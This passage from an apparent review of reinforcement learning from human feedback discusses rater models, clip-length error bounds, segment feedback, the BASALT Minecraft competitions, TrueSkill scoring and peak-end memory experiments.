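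The researchers repeated the question experiment on a map with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent, although the change was not significant. A good decision can lead to a bad outcome when chance is involved, and the wording evidently did not get people to judge the decision separately from the outcome.

### Whether raters know the best play

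The regret model assumes that raters can recognise perfect play, because a rater who doesn't know the best way to play can't tell how far an agent fell short of it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say it will be less true where raters have less expertise. They designed the delivery map so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to find from most positions. Regret still predicted the raters' answers better than partial return did, so the model can work even when raters don't fully know the best way to play.

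In the spaceship experiment, participants taught to calculate regret rated their ability to do so at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, while those taught partial return rated theirs at 6.0. The regret group also found it harder to focus, and the training did not bring their answers closer to regret. But the control group, which was taught no method, already matched regret in 72.9 per cent of answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people approximate regret by intuition and that training should encourage this instead of calculation.

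The objection therefore holds for exact regret but is weaker against a rough version. To compare two clips with the same start, a rater needs only the rewards earned and a sense of which final position is better, because the starting value cancels out. This is manageable when the whole map is visible but much harder in a game with hidden areas or long plans, where the errors may all go in one direction. A rater who forgets that brick roads carry double the penalty will consistently mark down a sensible detour around them, and a regret model will treat the detour as a mistake.

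The algorithm has a similar problem, because calculating regret requires the best play under the reward it is still learning, and that reward changes with each update. Knox and colleagues approximated the best play using a set of existing policies, in a game whose reward had only six weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a later method, contrastive preference learning, which avoids the calculation by learning the policy directly from the preferences.

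### What raters believe about the agent

Raters may also expect imperfect play after the clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge an action by what they think that particular agent will do next. In its example, a car can take a quick road along a cliff edge or a longer road far from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may train an imperfect driver to take that road and go over the edge.

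For games without chance, their model amounts to replacing $V^*$ in the regret formula with $V^b$, the total reward the rater expects the agent to collect. In the van example, suppose the rater thinks that an agent beside a sheep will hit it half the time and otherwise take the best route. The final position in clip $B$ is then worth $0.5 \times (-50) + 0.5 \times 44 = -3$ instead of 44. If the rater is sure the agent in $A$ will reach the destination, the gap between the clips grows from 6 to 53, because $V^b$ includes the risk of hitting the sheep, which a perfect driver would avoid.

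Dandekar and colleagues primed study participants to change their beliefs about the agent's abilities, and this produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. Raters can therefore judge the same clip differently depending on what they have heard about the agent or seen it do. A rater who sees only a second or two at a time has little evidence for judging the agent's abilities accurately.

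Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally expect the best play that the agent can achieve after training, which may be well short of perfect. They also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief, for comparisons of single steps answered without random error. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

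$$
\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma},
$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 could cost up to 100, because the agent might return to the same state again and again. The actual loss will usually be smaller, since most agents spend only part of their time in any one state. In simulations, the agents generally did best when the belief behind the preferences was close to this ideal, and assuming perfect play was often worse.

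## Choosing a clip length under a fixed viewing budget

A rater who considers what happens after a clip ends has to guess, and may guess wrong. Longer clips leave less to guess, but a rater with limited time gets through fewer of them. In August 2026, Assmus and colleagues combined both effects in one formula, as part of the theory behind SP3O, an algorithm that trains an agent on clip comparisons without a reward model.

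### A rater who guesses the rest of the play

The simulated rater gives a segment $A$ of $L$ steps the score

$$
S(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q(s_L, a_L).
$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, between 0 and 1 per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum covers every step except the last. $\hat Q$ is the rater's guess at the discounted reward from the last step onwards if the agent keeps playing as it does now, and it is within $\nu$ of the true value. The difference between two segments' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

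This score is easier for a rater to estimate than regret, because the rater only has to predict how the agent on the screen will play, not how a perfect player would. The score also leaves out the value of the starting position, which people in the delivery experiment took into account. A clip that starts beside the goal therefore scores higher than one that starts far away, even if the agent plays equally well in both.

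SP3O inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the difference in scores between two segments from the share of answers favouring each. If 35 of 50 answers favour $A$, the share is 0.7 and the estimated difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. This difference sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages the actions in each segment. A single answer would give a share of 0 or 1 and an infinite difference, so the calculation needs many answers to the same pair. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the guesses were exact, comparing segments would on average push the agent in the same direction as comparing whole trajectories.

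### The error bound

Suppose raters view $N$ steps in total, which makes $N/(2L)$ pairs. Assmus and colleagues average the scores to estimate how well the agent plays. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of this estimate is at most

$$
\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,
$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds the bound.

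The square-root term is the sampling error, and it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent values can stray from its expected value. If the values lie in a range of width $W$, the limit is $W\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives $W$. The number of pairs is $n = N/(2L)$, so doubling the clip length halves the number of pairs and raises the sampling error by 41 per cent.

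The other term, $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$, is the guessing error. It doesn't depend on $N$ because the proof allows all the guesses to be wrong in the same direction, and watching more clips wouldn't average out such an error. It shrinks as clips get longer because the guesses are then about a more distant, more heavily discounted future.

The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 20$, so scores lie between 0 and 100, and a guess can be off by a fifth of that range. For each of three budgets, it shows the clip length that gives the lowest bound, and the bound for the 25-step clips used in Atari. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not experimental results.

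| Steps viewed, $N$ | Best $L$ | Pairs | Sampling error | Guessing error | Bound | Bound at $L = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 25.3 |
| 100,000 | about 230 | about 220 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000,000 | about 370 | about 1,350 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 16.7 |

At 15 steps a second, the budgets come to 11 minutes, just under two hours, and about 18.5 hours of video. The best clips for the two larger budgets last 15 and 25 seconds, far longer than the clips used in 2017.

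The answer for the smallest budget, $L = 1$, is hard to take seriously as advice about people, because the sum in the score is then empty and the rater sees one step and judges it entirely by guessing the future. By the same arithmetic, the best length stays at 1 until $N$ reaches about 19,000 and then jumps to about 110. Going from one step to two raises the sampling error by 41 per cent but cuts the guessing error by only 1 per cent, so a slightly longer clip is worse even when a much longer one is better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best length is either 1 or at least about 110, whatever the values of $N$, $\delta$ and $\nu$.

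The best clip length depends heavily on $\nu$, the largest error a guess can have. If guesses were off by at most 5 instead of 20, the best length for 100,000 steps would be 1 instead of 230. Assmus and colleagues do not estimate $\nu$ for human raters, so anyone using the formula to set a clip length for human raters would have to measure $\nu$ first. The exact length matters less once long clips are the better choice. For 100,000 steps and $\nu = 20$, any length from 160 to 300 keeps the bound within 5 per cent of its minimum.

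The formula also counts only viewing time, whereas the 2017 rule for choosing clip length depended on how long raters take to understand a scene. If this takes three seconds per pair, as long as watching 45 steps, the budget covers $N/(2L+45)$ pairs. The best length for 10,000 steps then rises from 1 to about 70, although the bound is only slightly lower at 70 than at 1.

Raters' limited memory would favour shorter clips, but the formula does not lower a rater's accuracy as clips get longer. It assumes that someone watching 25 seconds of play remembers every step equally well.

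### Tests on simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three MuJoCo robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They compared it with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which learn from whole trajectories. Before each of 100 updates, the agent recorded ten trajectories. Online DPO and P3O used all 45 possible pairs, and ZPG used 25. SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, with the same total number of steps as the 45 trajectory pairs.

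The researchers then made the episodes longer and measured the average reward per step over 100 training runs. On Swimmer, SP3O improved with longer episodes, while P3O, Online DPO and ZPG declined. On HalfCheetah, SP3O and P3O stayed flat, while Online DPO and ZPG declined. On Ant, SP3O and Online DPO improved, P3O stayed flat and ZPG declined. With the longest episodes, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths beat every rival on each robot. This comparison favors SP3O because it counts the best of three segment lengths for each robot.

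SP3O got 50 times as many comparisons from the same amount of viewing. With episodes of 1,000 steps, 45 trajectory pairs contain 90,000 steps, which is enough for 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. The simulated rater answered each comparison 50 times, giving 112,500 answers per update and over 11 million in the whole run. At 20 steps a second, one person would need 125 hours to watch every pair in the run once. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using fixed rules or AI judges instead of people.

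A separate study on HalfCheetah tested segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps under six budgets, from a sixteenth of the original to twice the original, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose with the budget, as one would expect from the formula. But the study used $\gamma = 0.99$, for which the formula never gives a best length between 2 and about 110, so the result supports the general tendency but not the formula's numbers.

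The rater in these tests also had an advantage over any person, because its "guess" was the actual discounted reward from the rest of the recording. If the rewards inside a clip are added to those that follow it, the total is the same wherever the clip ends. A 5-step clip and a 40-step clip with the same start therefore got nearly the same score. The scores did not match exactly because the researchers counted an equal number of later steps for both clips in a pair. Changing $L$ changed how many pairs fit within the budget and how many actions shared the credit for each answer, but it hardly changed what the rater was judging. The experiments are therefore more informative about the segment length an algorithm should train on than about the clip length a person should watch.

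### Cutting an episode into segments

The error bound assumes that the algorithm receives the rater's scores directly. Real raters usually choose between two answers, which can lose most of the information in a long clip. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse this loss for a rater who watches every episode in full. They divide each episode's $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and collect one answer per segment, so changing $m$ changes the number of answers but not the viewing time.

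In one version, the answer is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If a segment's rewards add up to $R$, the probability of a thumbs up is $1/(1+e^{-R})$. Du and colleagues measure how much reward the agent loses while it learns, compared with perfect play from the start. (Researchers call this total regret too, but here it describes a whole training run and not a clip.) Their upper limit on the loss contains the factor

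$$
\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),
$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case.

Their simulations used $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, which makes the factor about 72 billion for one segment, 148 for five and 3.5 for twenty. A perfect 100-step episode totals 50, and one bad step lowers that to 49. The probability of a thumbs up rounds to 1 in both cases, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the bad step. In a 5-step segment, one bad step lowers the total from 2.5 to 1.5 and the probability from 0.92 to 0.82, a difference that repeated answers can reveal. The simulated agents' losses fell quickly as the number of segments rose.

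In the other version, the rater reports the sum of the rewards with some random noise, and the number of segments makes almost no difference. Cutting the episode more finely gives more reports, but each covers fewer steps. Du and colleagues explain that these effects cancel out when estimating the reward of a whole episode. The problem with long segments in the thumbs version therefore comes from having only two answers to describe a wide range of quality. If people could report totals reliably, long clips would do little harm in this respect.

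Clip comparisons fall between these versions. The rater still gives one of two answers, but the probability of each depends on how much the clips' totals differ. If two 100-step episodes are perfect except for a single bad step in one, their totals differ by 1, and the better one wins with probability 0.73. The answer becomes uninformative only when one clip is far better than the other, which is more likely with long clips because their totals can differ by more.

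Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results to tasks with too many states to list one by one. Their lower limit on the worst-case loss in the thumbs version multiplies the exponential factor by $\sqrt{m}$, so adding more segments eventually stops helping. With the values above, the product falls from about 72 billion for one segment to 15.6 for twenty and 11.7 for fifty, then rises to 12.8 for a hundred. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the first twenty segments. These calculated figures leave out the factors that do not depend on $m$.

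Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut an episode based on its full content. In their analysis, fitting the cuts to the content helps very little, and equal segments give the best guarantee. But they assume the rater judges equally well wherever the cuts fall. Du and colleagues describe annotators of driving footage who concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time, such as crossing an intersection or parking. A person may find it harder to judge a clip that stops halfway through a turn.

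### The segment length used in training

*PAWS* shortened only the pieces used to update the agent, and the agent's average success rate across ten simulated robot-arm tasks fell from 78.2 per cent with 64-step pieces to 75.8 with 32, 69.9 with 16 and 64.3 with 8.

The labels compared whole 64-step segments, so the scoring network could divide each segment's total score among its steps in any way. *PAWS* gives every action in a piece the same weight in the update, and that weight rises exponentially with the piece's total score. Short pieces are less like the segments the network learned to score, so their weights depend more on how it divided the totals.

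Another test changed the length of the labelled segments but kept the amount of labelled footage roughly constant, using, for example, 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments or 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. Performance stayed fairly stable when the algorithm updated the agent on whole segments. When it used scores for single steps instead, performance dropped sharply as the labelled segments grew from one step to about 16, and stayed low for longer segments. With simulated labels, then, much of the harm from long segments came from splitting their scores into steps.

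The footage came from four policies of different skill, so the quality of play stayed fairly even within a segment. The researchers expect single-step weights to work better where good and bad actions are mixed. They also collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people on two of the tasks. One of the two versions of *PAWS* beat every rival on each task, but this test did not vary the segment length.

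In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) score each step by comparing it with a typical step of the agent's own play. SPPO, an earlier algorithm, averages such scores over the whole episode. The researchers varied the number of steps in the average, the comparison horizon, and found that performance fell in most MuJoCo tasks as the horizon grew. Averaging gives idle steps as much credit as the ones that helped.

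The results were probably opposite because the step scores came from different sources. Colaço Carr and colleagues could compute them from the task's own rewards, so averaging only removed accurate detail. *PAWS* had to infer them from labels on whole segments, and using longer pieces reduced the effect of errors in the inferred scores. An algorithm that learns from people's clip comparisons also has to infer its step scores, so it is closer to *PAWS*.

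## Comparing whole episodes: the BASALT competitions in Minecraft

Clip comparisons suit tasks in which a rater can judge play one short event at a time. A rater can't judge the building of a village-style house this way, because the result depends on the finished building and the player must also have left the neighbouring houses intact throughout. The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set four tasks of this kind in Minecraft, and raters compared complete attempts at them.

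### The four tasks

In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has to find a natural cave and stop inside it. In the waterfall task, it starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and has to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The other two tasks start in a village. In one, the agent builds a pen next to a house and leads a pair of animals into the pen. In the other, it builds a new house in the village's style, then gives a brief tour of it. The agent must not harm the village in either task, for example by taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers.

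*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset from the 2022 competition that includes more than 13,000 attempts by human players. The table shows their time limits and how long they took on average.

| Task | Time limit | Steps at the limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 min | 3,600 | 1 min 0 s |
| Make a waterfall | 5 min | 6,000 | 1 min 24 s |
| Build an animal pen | 5 min | 6,000 | 1 min 59 s |
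| Build a village house | 12 min | 14,400 | 6 min 31 s |

Part of each task is knowing when to stop. In 2021, agents could end an episode by throwing a snowball, which in the waterfall task also counted as taking the picture. In 2022, human players quit through the game menu when they had finished. Otherwise, their episodes ended when they died or ran out of time. People sometimes failed to stop. In 67 recordings, the player found a cave and then went to look for others, and in one other recording, the player built a waterfall and stared at it for three minutes until time ran out.

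### What a two-second clip would miss

Two seconds of Minecraft contain 40 steps, or one 360th of the longest house-building episode. A clip from the end of a cave episode might at least show the agent standing in a cave, but in the waterfall task even the ending can mislead. The organisers gave entrants a simple agent that imitated human players, and Shah and colleagues found that it learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make any. A clip of its last two seconds could show a good view of a natural waterfall, and the rater would need the earlier footage to see that the agent had never emptied its bucket.

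Similarly, in the pen task, the final seconds might show two cows behind a fence, but not whether the agent found them in a field or took them from a villager's pen.

Damage to the village is also easy to miss because it can be brief. Suppose an agent spends two seconds of a 12-minute episode breaking a villager's wall. A randomly chosen two-second clip has about a 1 in 180 chance of showing any of it. A rater who watched 100 such clips would still have a 57 per cent chance of missing the damage.

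Clips can still help teach an agent to avoid damage. Over many episodes, some clips would show walls breaking, and a reward model could learn to penalise such damage wherever it occurs. Clips help much less when success depends on how moments far apart in an episode relate to each other, as with the stolen cows or the style of a finished house.

### How TrueSkill turns matches into scores

The organisers ran every agent in several test worlds and recorded the results. For each match, they chose two agents, a task and a world seed, the number Minecraft uses to generate its landscape. Both agents therefore started in the same place, so neither had the advantage of starting closer to a cave. The rater then picked the better attempt or declared a draw.

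TrueSkill describes an agent's skill by a bell curve with a mean $\mu$, the best estimate of the skill, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty about it. It also assumes that an agent's performance varies from match to match, with a standard deviation $\beta$. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent $A$ beats agent $B$ is

$$
P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),
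$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, but the scores belong to whole agents instead of single clips.

After each match, Bayes' theorem gives new means and standard deviations. By default, a new agent starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another, the winner's mean rises to 29.4, the loser's falls to 20.6, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. Later results change the scores less unless they are surprising. For example, if two agents have means of 30 and 20 and both have a standard deviation of 1, a win for the favourite moves each mean by only 0.02, but an upset moves each by 0.36. A draw brings the means closer together.

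Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to the Elo system used in chess because Elo doesn't measure uncertainty and handles only two players at a time. The BASALT organisers used TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates to choose which pair to compare next, favouring matches that would reduce the uncertainty most.

Each agent received a score for every task. To combine these scores in 2021, the organisers subtracted the task's average score from each and divided by the standard deviation of the entrants' scores. If that standard deviation was below 1, they divided by 1 instead. Otherwise, tiny differences on a task where all the agents performed almost equally could have decided the competition.

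### What the 2021 comparisons could settle

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that a reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons. At the end, a submission's score typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the difference between two scores had a standard deviation of about 1. Two agents therefore had to be roughly 2 points apart to be clearly separated.

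On the house task, the comparisons did not clearly separate the ten teams and the imitation baseline, whose scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18. With so little spread, the organisers' rule would have divided the scores by 1, so the differences are in TrueSkill points and are well within the uncertainty. Shah and colleagues likewise conclude that entrants made little progress on houses.

The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 across the tasks, and the fourth averaged 0.05. The organisers think third place was well ahead of fourth, but that repeating the evaluation could plausibly change the order of the top three. These three teams had different strengths. KAIROS, the winner, scored 2.81 on waterfalls but was below average on caves and houses, while obsidian did best on caves and NotYourRL on pens.

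During the competition, a public leaderboard ranked the entries using a smaller set of comparisons made on the website. The set was too small to be of much use, and the final ranking was completely different.

Draws were one reason the organisers needed so many matches. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* reports that 80 per cent of matches in 2021 were draws. A draw is evidence that two agents are about equally good, which helps with ranking. It would help much less with training, since a rater can declare a draw between two failures that went wrong in entirely different ways.

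### Raters and judging time in 2022

For the second competition, the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked for at least five hours of experience playing Minecraft, and raters had to pass a short test of their knowledge of the game. Raters also had to explain every verdict in at least 100 characters. The organisers read these explanations and removed poor answers, which they found substantially improved quality.

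The evaluation dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 raters, who spent 273 hours on them. The videos show 17 players: the agents of the top 13 teams, the imitation baseline, an agent that acted at random and two human experts. Besides choosing the better player, raters answered direct questions about what each player had achieved and comparative questions about how well the players had done it.

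| Task | Comparisons | Average time per comparison | Direct questions | Comparative questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 5 min 0 s | 1 | 7 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 4 min 56 s | 2 | 4 |
| Build an animal pen | 914 | 5 min 20 s | 6 | 4 |
| Build a village house | 731 | 6 min 15 s | 1 | 7 |

These times include watching, answering the questions and writing the explanation. They average 5.4 minutes, or 65 to 110 times as long as the three to five seconds that raters took to compare a pair of short clips in 2017. At four seconds a pair, raters could have compared about 246,000 pairs in the same 273 hours. The organisers spent $14,849 on the evaluation, or nearly $5 per comparison.

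Raters may not have watched the house-building videos closely. Two videos of the average length for human players would take six and a half minutes even if they played side by side, which is longer than raters spent on the whole form. Many of the agents' videos may have been shorter, or raters may have skipped through them. Anyone who skipped could have missed brief damage to the village, and catching such damage is one of the main reasons for showing the whole episode. Milani and colleagues don't report how much of each video raters watched, or how often two raters agreed about the same pair.

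The ranking is nevertheless believable. The human experts came first, with average scores of 2.43 and 2.17, far ahead of the winning agent, GoUp, at 0.73. The imitation baseline scored −0.32 and the random agent −1.35. Draws fell to between 27 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. The agents had improved, because entrants could now start from a model that could already move around in Minecraft. But the organisers had also replaced hired contractors with online raters, and they acknowledge that this might explain the fall in draws.

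Scores from different years are not comparable because each score depends on the other agents in the contest, so the winning averages of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 don't show that the two winners were about equally good. To avoid this problem, Milani and colleagues suggest using the 2022 videos as a permanent set of opponents for new agents. Labels on finished agents can therefore stay useful, whereas Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting new clip labels because their agent's behaviour changed during training.

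### What the extra questions explain

A verdict on a whole episode covers everything the agent did, including side effects and mistakes that nobody listed in advance. Because it covers so much, it gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 proposal that an agent could get a low score for no obvious reason. They planned to ask raters about specific features of the agent's play, but expected this to solve only part of the problem, since features that no question covered might influence raters too.

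In the 2022 competition, raters of the pen task reported whether each player had harmed the village, fully enclosed the pen, put in at least two animals of the same type, kept out other types, included a gate and built next to a house. They then compared the players on their choice of location, search for animals, skill at penning them and resemblance to a human player.

The answers showed weaknesses that the overall scores did not. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as reliably as the human experts, but did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect a fault in the part of the program meant to recognise caves, a diagnosis that a developer could act on.

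The questions also collect more information from the same viewing time. Including the overall verdicts, the 3,049 comparisons produced 27,905 answers, or one for every 35 seconds of work. The extra answers are not independent, since a player who never built a pen fails most of the pen questions. But answering the extra questions takes far less time than watching another pair of videos.

The answer to a single question can be misleading. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to score poorly on every question except the one about harm, because an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage. A reward based only on the harm question would favour doing nothing.

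The written explanations show another limit of comparisons, which is that a player can win without completing the task. In one waterfall match, a rater preferred a player who had not finished the task, because the other could not even climb the mountain.

None of these answers identifies a moment in the video. If a rater reports that a pen has no gate, the developer knows what is missing, but a learning algorithm still has to infer when the agent should have built it. When a player harms the village, the mistake happens at a particular time, but the form doesn't record it. Raters could record the time with event marks.

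### How entrants used human feedback

Entrants could also use human feedback in training. In both years, the organisers allowed up to ten hours of it across all four tasks when they retrained the leading entries. At the 2022 average of 5.4 minutes per comparison, ten hours is enough for about 111 whole-episode comparisons, or 28 per task. Raters could work faster without the extra questions, but the number would still be small. The same ten hours is enough for 9,000 clip comparisons at four seconds each.

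None of the top teams in 2021 used this allowance. KAIROS did collect human labels, but for single images. People labelled 81,888 frames from recordings of human play by what was visible, such as a cave, an open space or animals inside a pen (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft*). More than half of the labels were "none", and fewer than 1 per cent marked animals in a pen.

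The team trained a network to recognise these scenes and wrote a program that used its output to choose the next subtask. For example, when the network was confident that the agent was inside a cave, the program made the agent throw the snowball. A frame label is as precise in time as feedback can be, but it describes a scene without judging the play. The team supplied that judgement by deciding what the agent should do in each scene.

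The team NotYourRL, which placed third in 2021, planned to follow the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human comparisons. Instead, it used a program that labelled pairs of clips by ranking human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80 per cent of these labels correctly on every task, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left the reward model out of its final entry. The network may have learned from the labels to recognise human play without learning what the task required. The failure is therefore weak evidence about clip comparisons made by people.

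In 2022, GoUp won with an approach much like that of KAIROS the year before. The team labelled images from recordings of human play, trained networks to detect targets such as caves and animals, and wrote scripts for the parts of each task that it could describe in code. The second- and third-placed teams relied on the recordings.

Two other teams tried to learn from comparisons. KAIROS returned with a combination of imitation and a reward model trained on people's choices between videos, and KABasalt worked on a similar combination. Their agents averaged −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the imitation baseline, although both teams won research prizes for their ideas. These results are weak evidence against training on comparisons, because KABasalt spent much of its effort making incompatible software work together. Neither competition produced a leading agent that had learned from people's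 comparisons of whole episodes.

Goecks and colleagues used such comparisons to test their 2021 agent, collecting 268 from seven people. This gave them only about 67 for each task, so the scores were much less certain than in the official contest. On waterfalls, their agent scored 26.5 and human players 24.4, which they count as beating the humans. But the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.1, as large as the difference. The organisers had matched the worlds, but the team picked videos at random, so some players may have had an easier start.

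### Whole attempts labelled by a program

Jelley and colleagues successfully trained an agent on comparisons of complete attempts, but under much easier conditions. Each attempt to reach a launch pad lasted at most ten seconds, which is closer to a long clip than to a BASALT episode. A program supplied every label, so the experiment did not test human attention or memory.

Labeling with the program also took almost no effort, so the researchers could compare each of their 1,000 recorded training attempts with every other, which gave nearly 500,000 pairs. They estimate that a person could label 100 pairs in less than an hour, but at the pace of the BASALT raters, 100 comparisons would take nine hours.

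Even in ten-second attempts, the reward model could reward the wrong feature. In one version, the network received a random transformation of the images instead of the features that the agent had learned. When the right-hand pad was the goal, adding comparisons lowered this version's accuracy on new pairs to about 20 per cent. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to prefer short attempts from one starting point, because 84 per cent of the successful runs to that pad began there. A label on a whole attempt couldn't show whether the attempt had won because of where it began or where it ended. The BASALT rule of matching starting points would remove this confusion, since a starting point shared by both videos can't explain why one of them won.

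The right-hand pad was also harder for the agent itself. Only 1 per cent of its successful runs to that pad came from starting points on the right, so in half of all episodes it almost never did anything the reward model could encourage. After a day of training, it reached the pad only about 40 per cent of the time. Rewarding whole attempts can make good ones more common only if the agent already produces some. The researchers solved this by first training the agent to imitate the fifth of the recorded attempts with the highest predicted rewards.

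When raters spend most of their time watching, they can also give more information by ranking several videos together. Jelley and colleagues calculate that ranking five attempts yields ten comparisons, or two per video watched, whereas an ordinary pair yields half a comparison per video. They count this as a fourfold gain in information, but the ten comparisons overlap. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, the result for $A$ and $C$ adds nothing. Five attempts can be ranked in 120 ways, so a ranking provides at most 6.9 bits, or about 1.4 per video, nearly three times as much as a pair. TrueSkill can use such rankings directly. But a rater who ranked five house-building episodes would have to remember up to an hour of play, and might favour the attempts with the best moments or endings.

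## How people remember long sequences: the peak-end experiments

A rater who compares two five-minute episodes has to reduce each one to a single impression before choosing. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Fredrickson began to study how people form such impressions. They recorded how people felt from moment to moment during an experience, asked for an overall judgment afterwards, and looked for the moments that best predicted that judgment. Most of the experiences were unpleasant, such as cold water, medical procedures and films of surgery.

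People's judgments often broke the rule that extra minutes of pain can only make an experience worse and extra minutes of pleasure can only make it better. Their judgments would have followed this rule if they had added up what they felt, as the partial-return formula assumes people do with rewards.

### Films of different lengths

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students six pleasant films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as one of a surgical amputation. Each film had a version of about half a minute and another roughly three times as long. Every student saw half of the films in the short version and half in the long one. While watching, students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film,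 they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

Tripling the films' length raised the average discomfort rating from 55 to 65, but raised the average pleasure rating only from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. The long films of a puppy and of waves on a beach got lower ratings than the short ones, although viewers still felt positive until close to the end.

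The table shows how well each measure predicted the students' overall ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The peak is the most extreme slider position during a film, and the end is the average position over the last ten seconds.

| Measure | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
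| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Length, allowing for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Once the researchers controlled for the peak and the end, a film's length had almost no effect on its rating. Long unpleasant films got worse ratings because viewers felt worse as the films went on. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this duration neglect, meaning that duration has little or no independent effect on how people later evaluate an experience. The students had noticed the difference in length, since on average they estimated that the long films lasted twice as long as the short ones.

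The films are better evidence about length than about which moments count. The researchers chose films without a plot, whose content hardly changed from start to finish, so the peak, the end and the average were much alike. Using the average feeling over the film instead of the peak and end told them nothing new, and for unpleasant films the end added almost nothing to the peak. The choice between these measures matters much more for game clips, because an episode can go from aimless wandering to a major success or failure within seconds.

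In a follow-up, 96 other students watched the same films and ranked them by how they would affect most people. Half knew about the ranking beforehand, and the others learned of it only after watching. For unpleasant films, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 in the group that knew and 0.12 in the group that didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. Raters of game video know in advance that they will have to choose, so they are more like the group that knew, which still gave length little weight.

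### Cold water with a milder ending

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people would choose the longer of two painful experiences. Thirty-two male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. Most found the final 30 seconds less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students, who then chose which trial to repeat.

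The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose it. In a repeat of the experiment, 37 people did the trials without rating their discomfort along the way, and 24 of them chose the long one. Across both experiments, two thirds of the participants chose the long trial.

The preference depended on how the trial ended. In the original experiment, discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds for 21 students, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose the long trial and six the short one.

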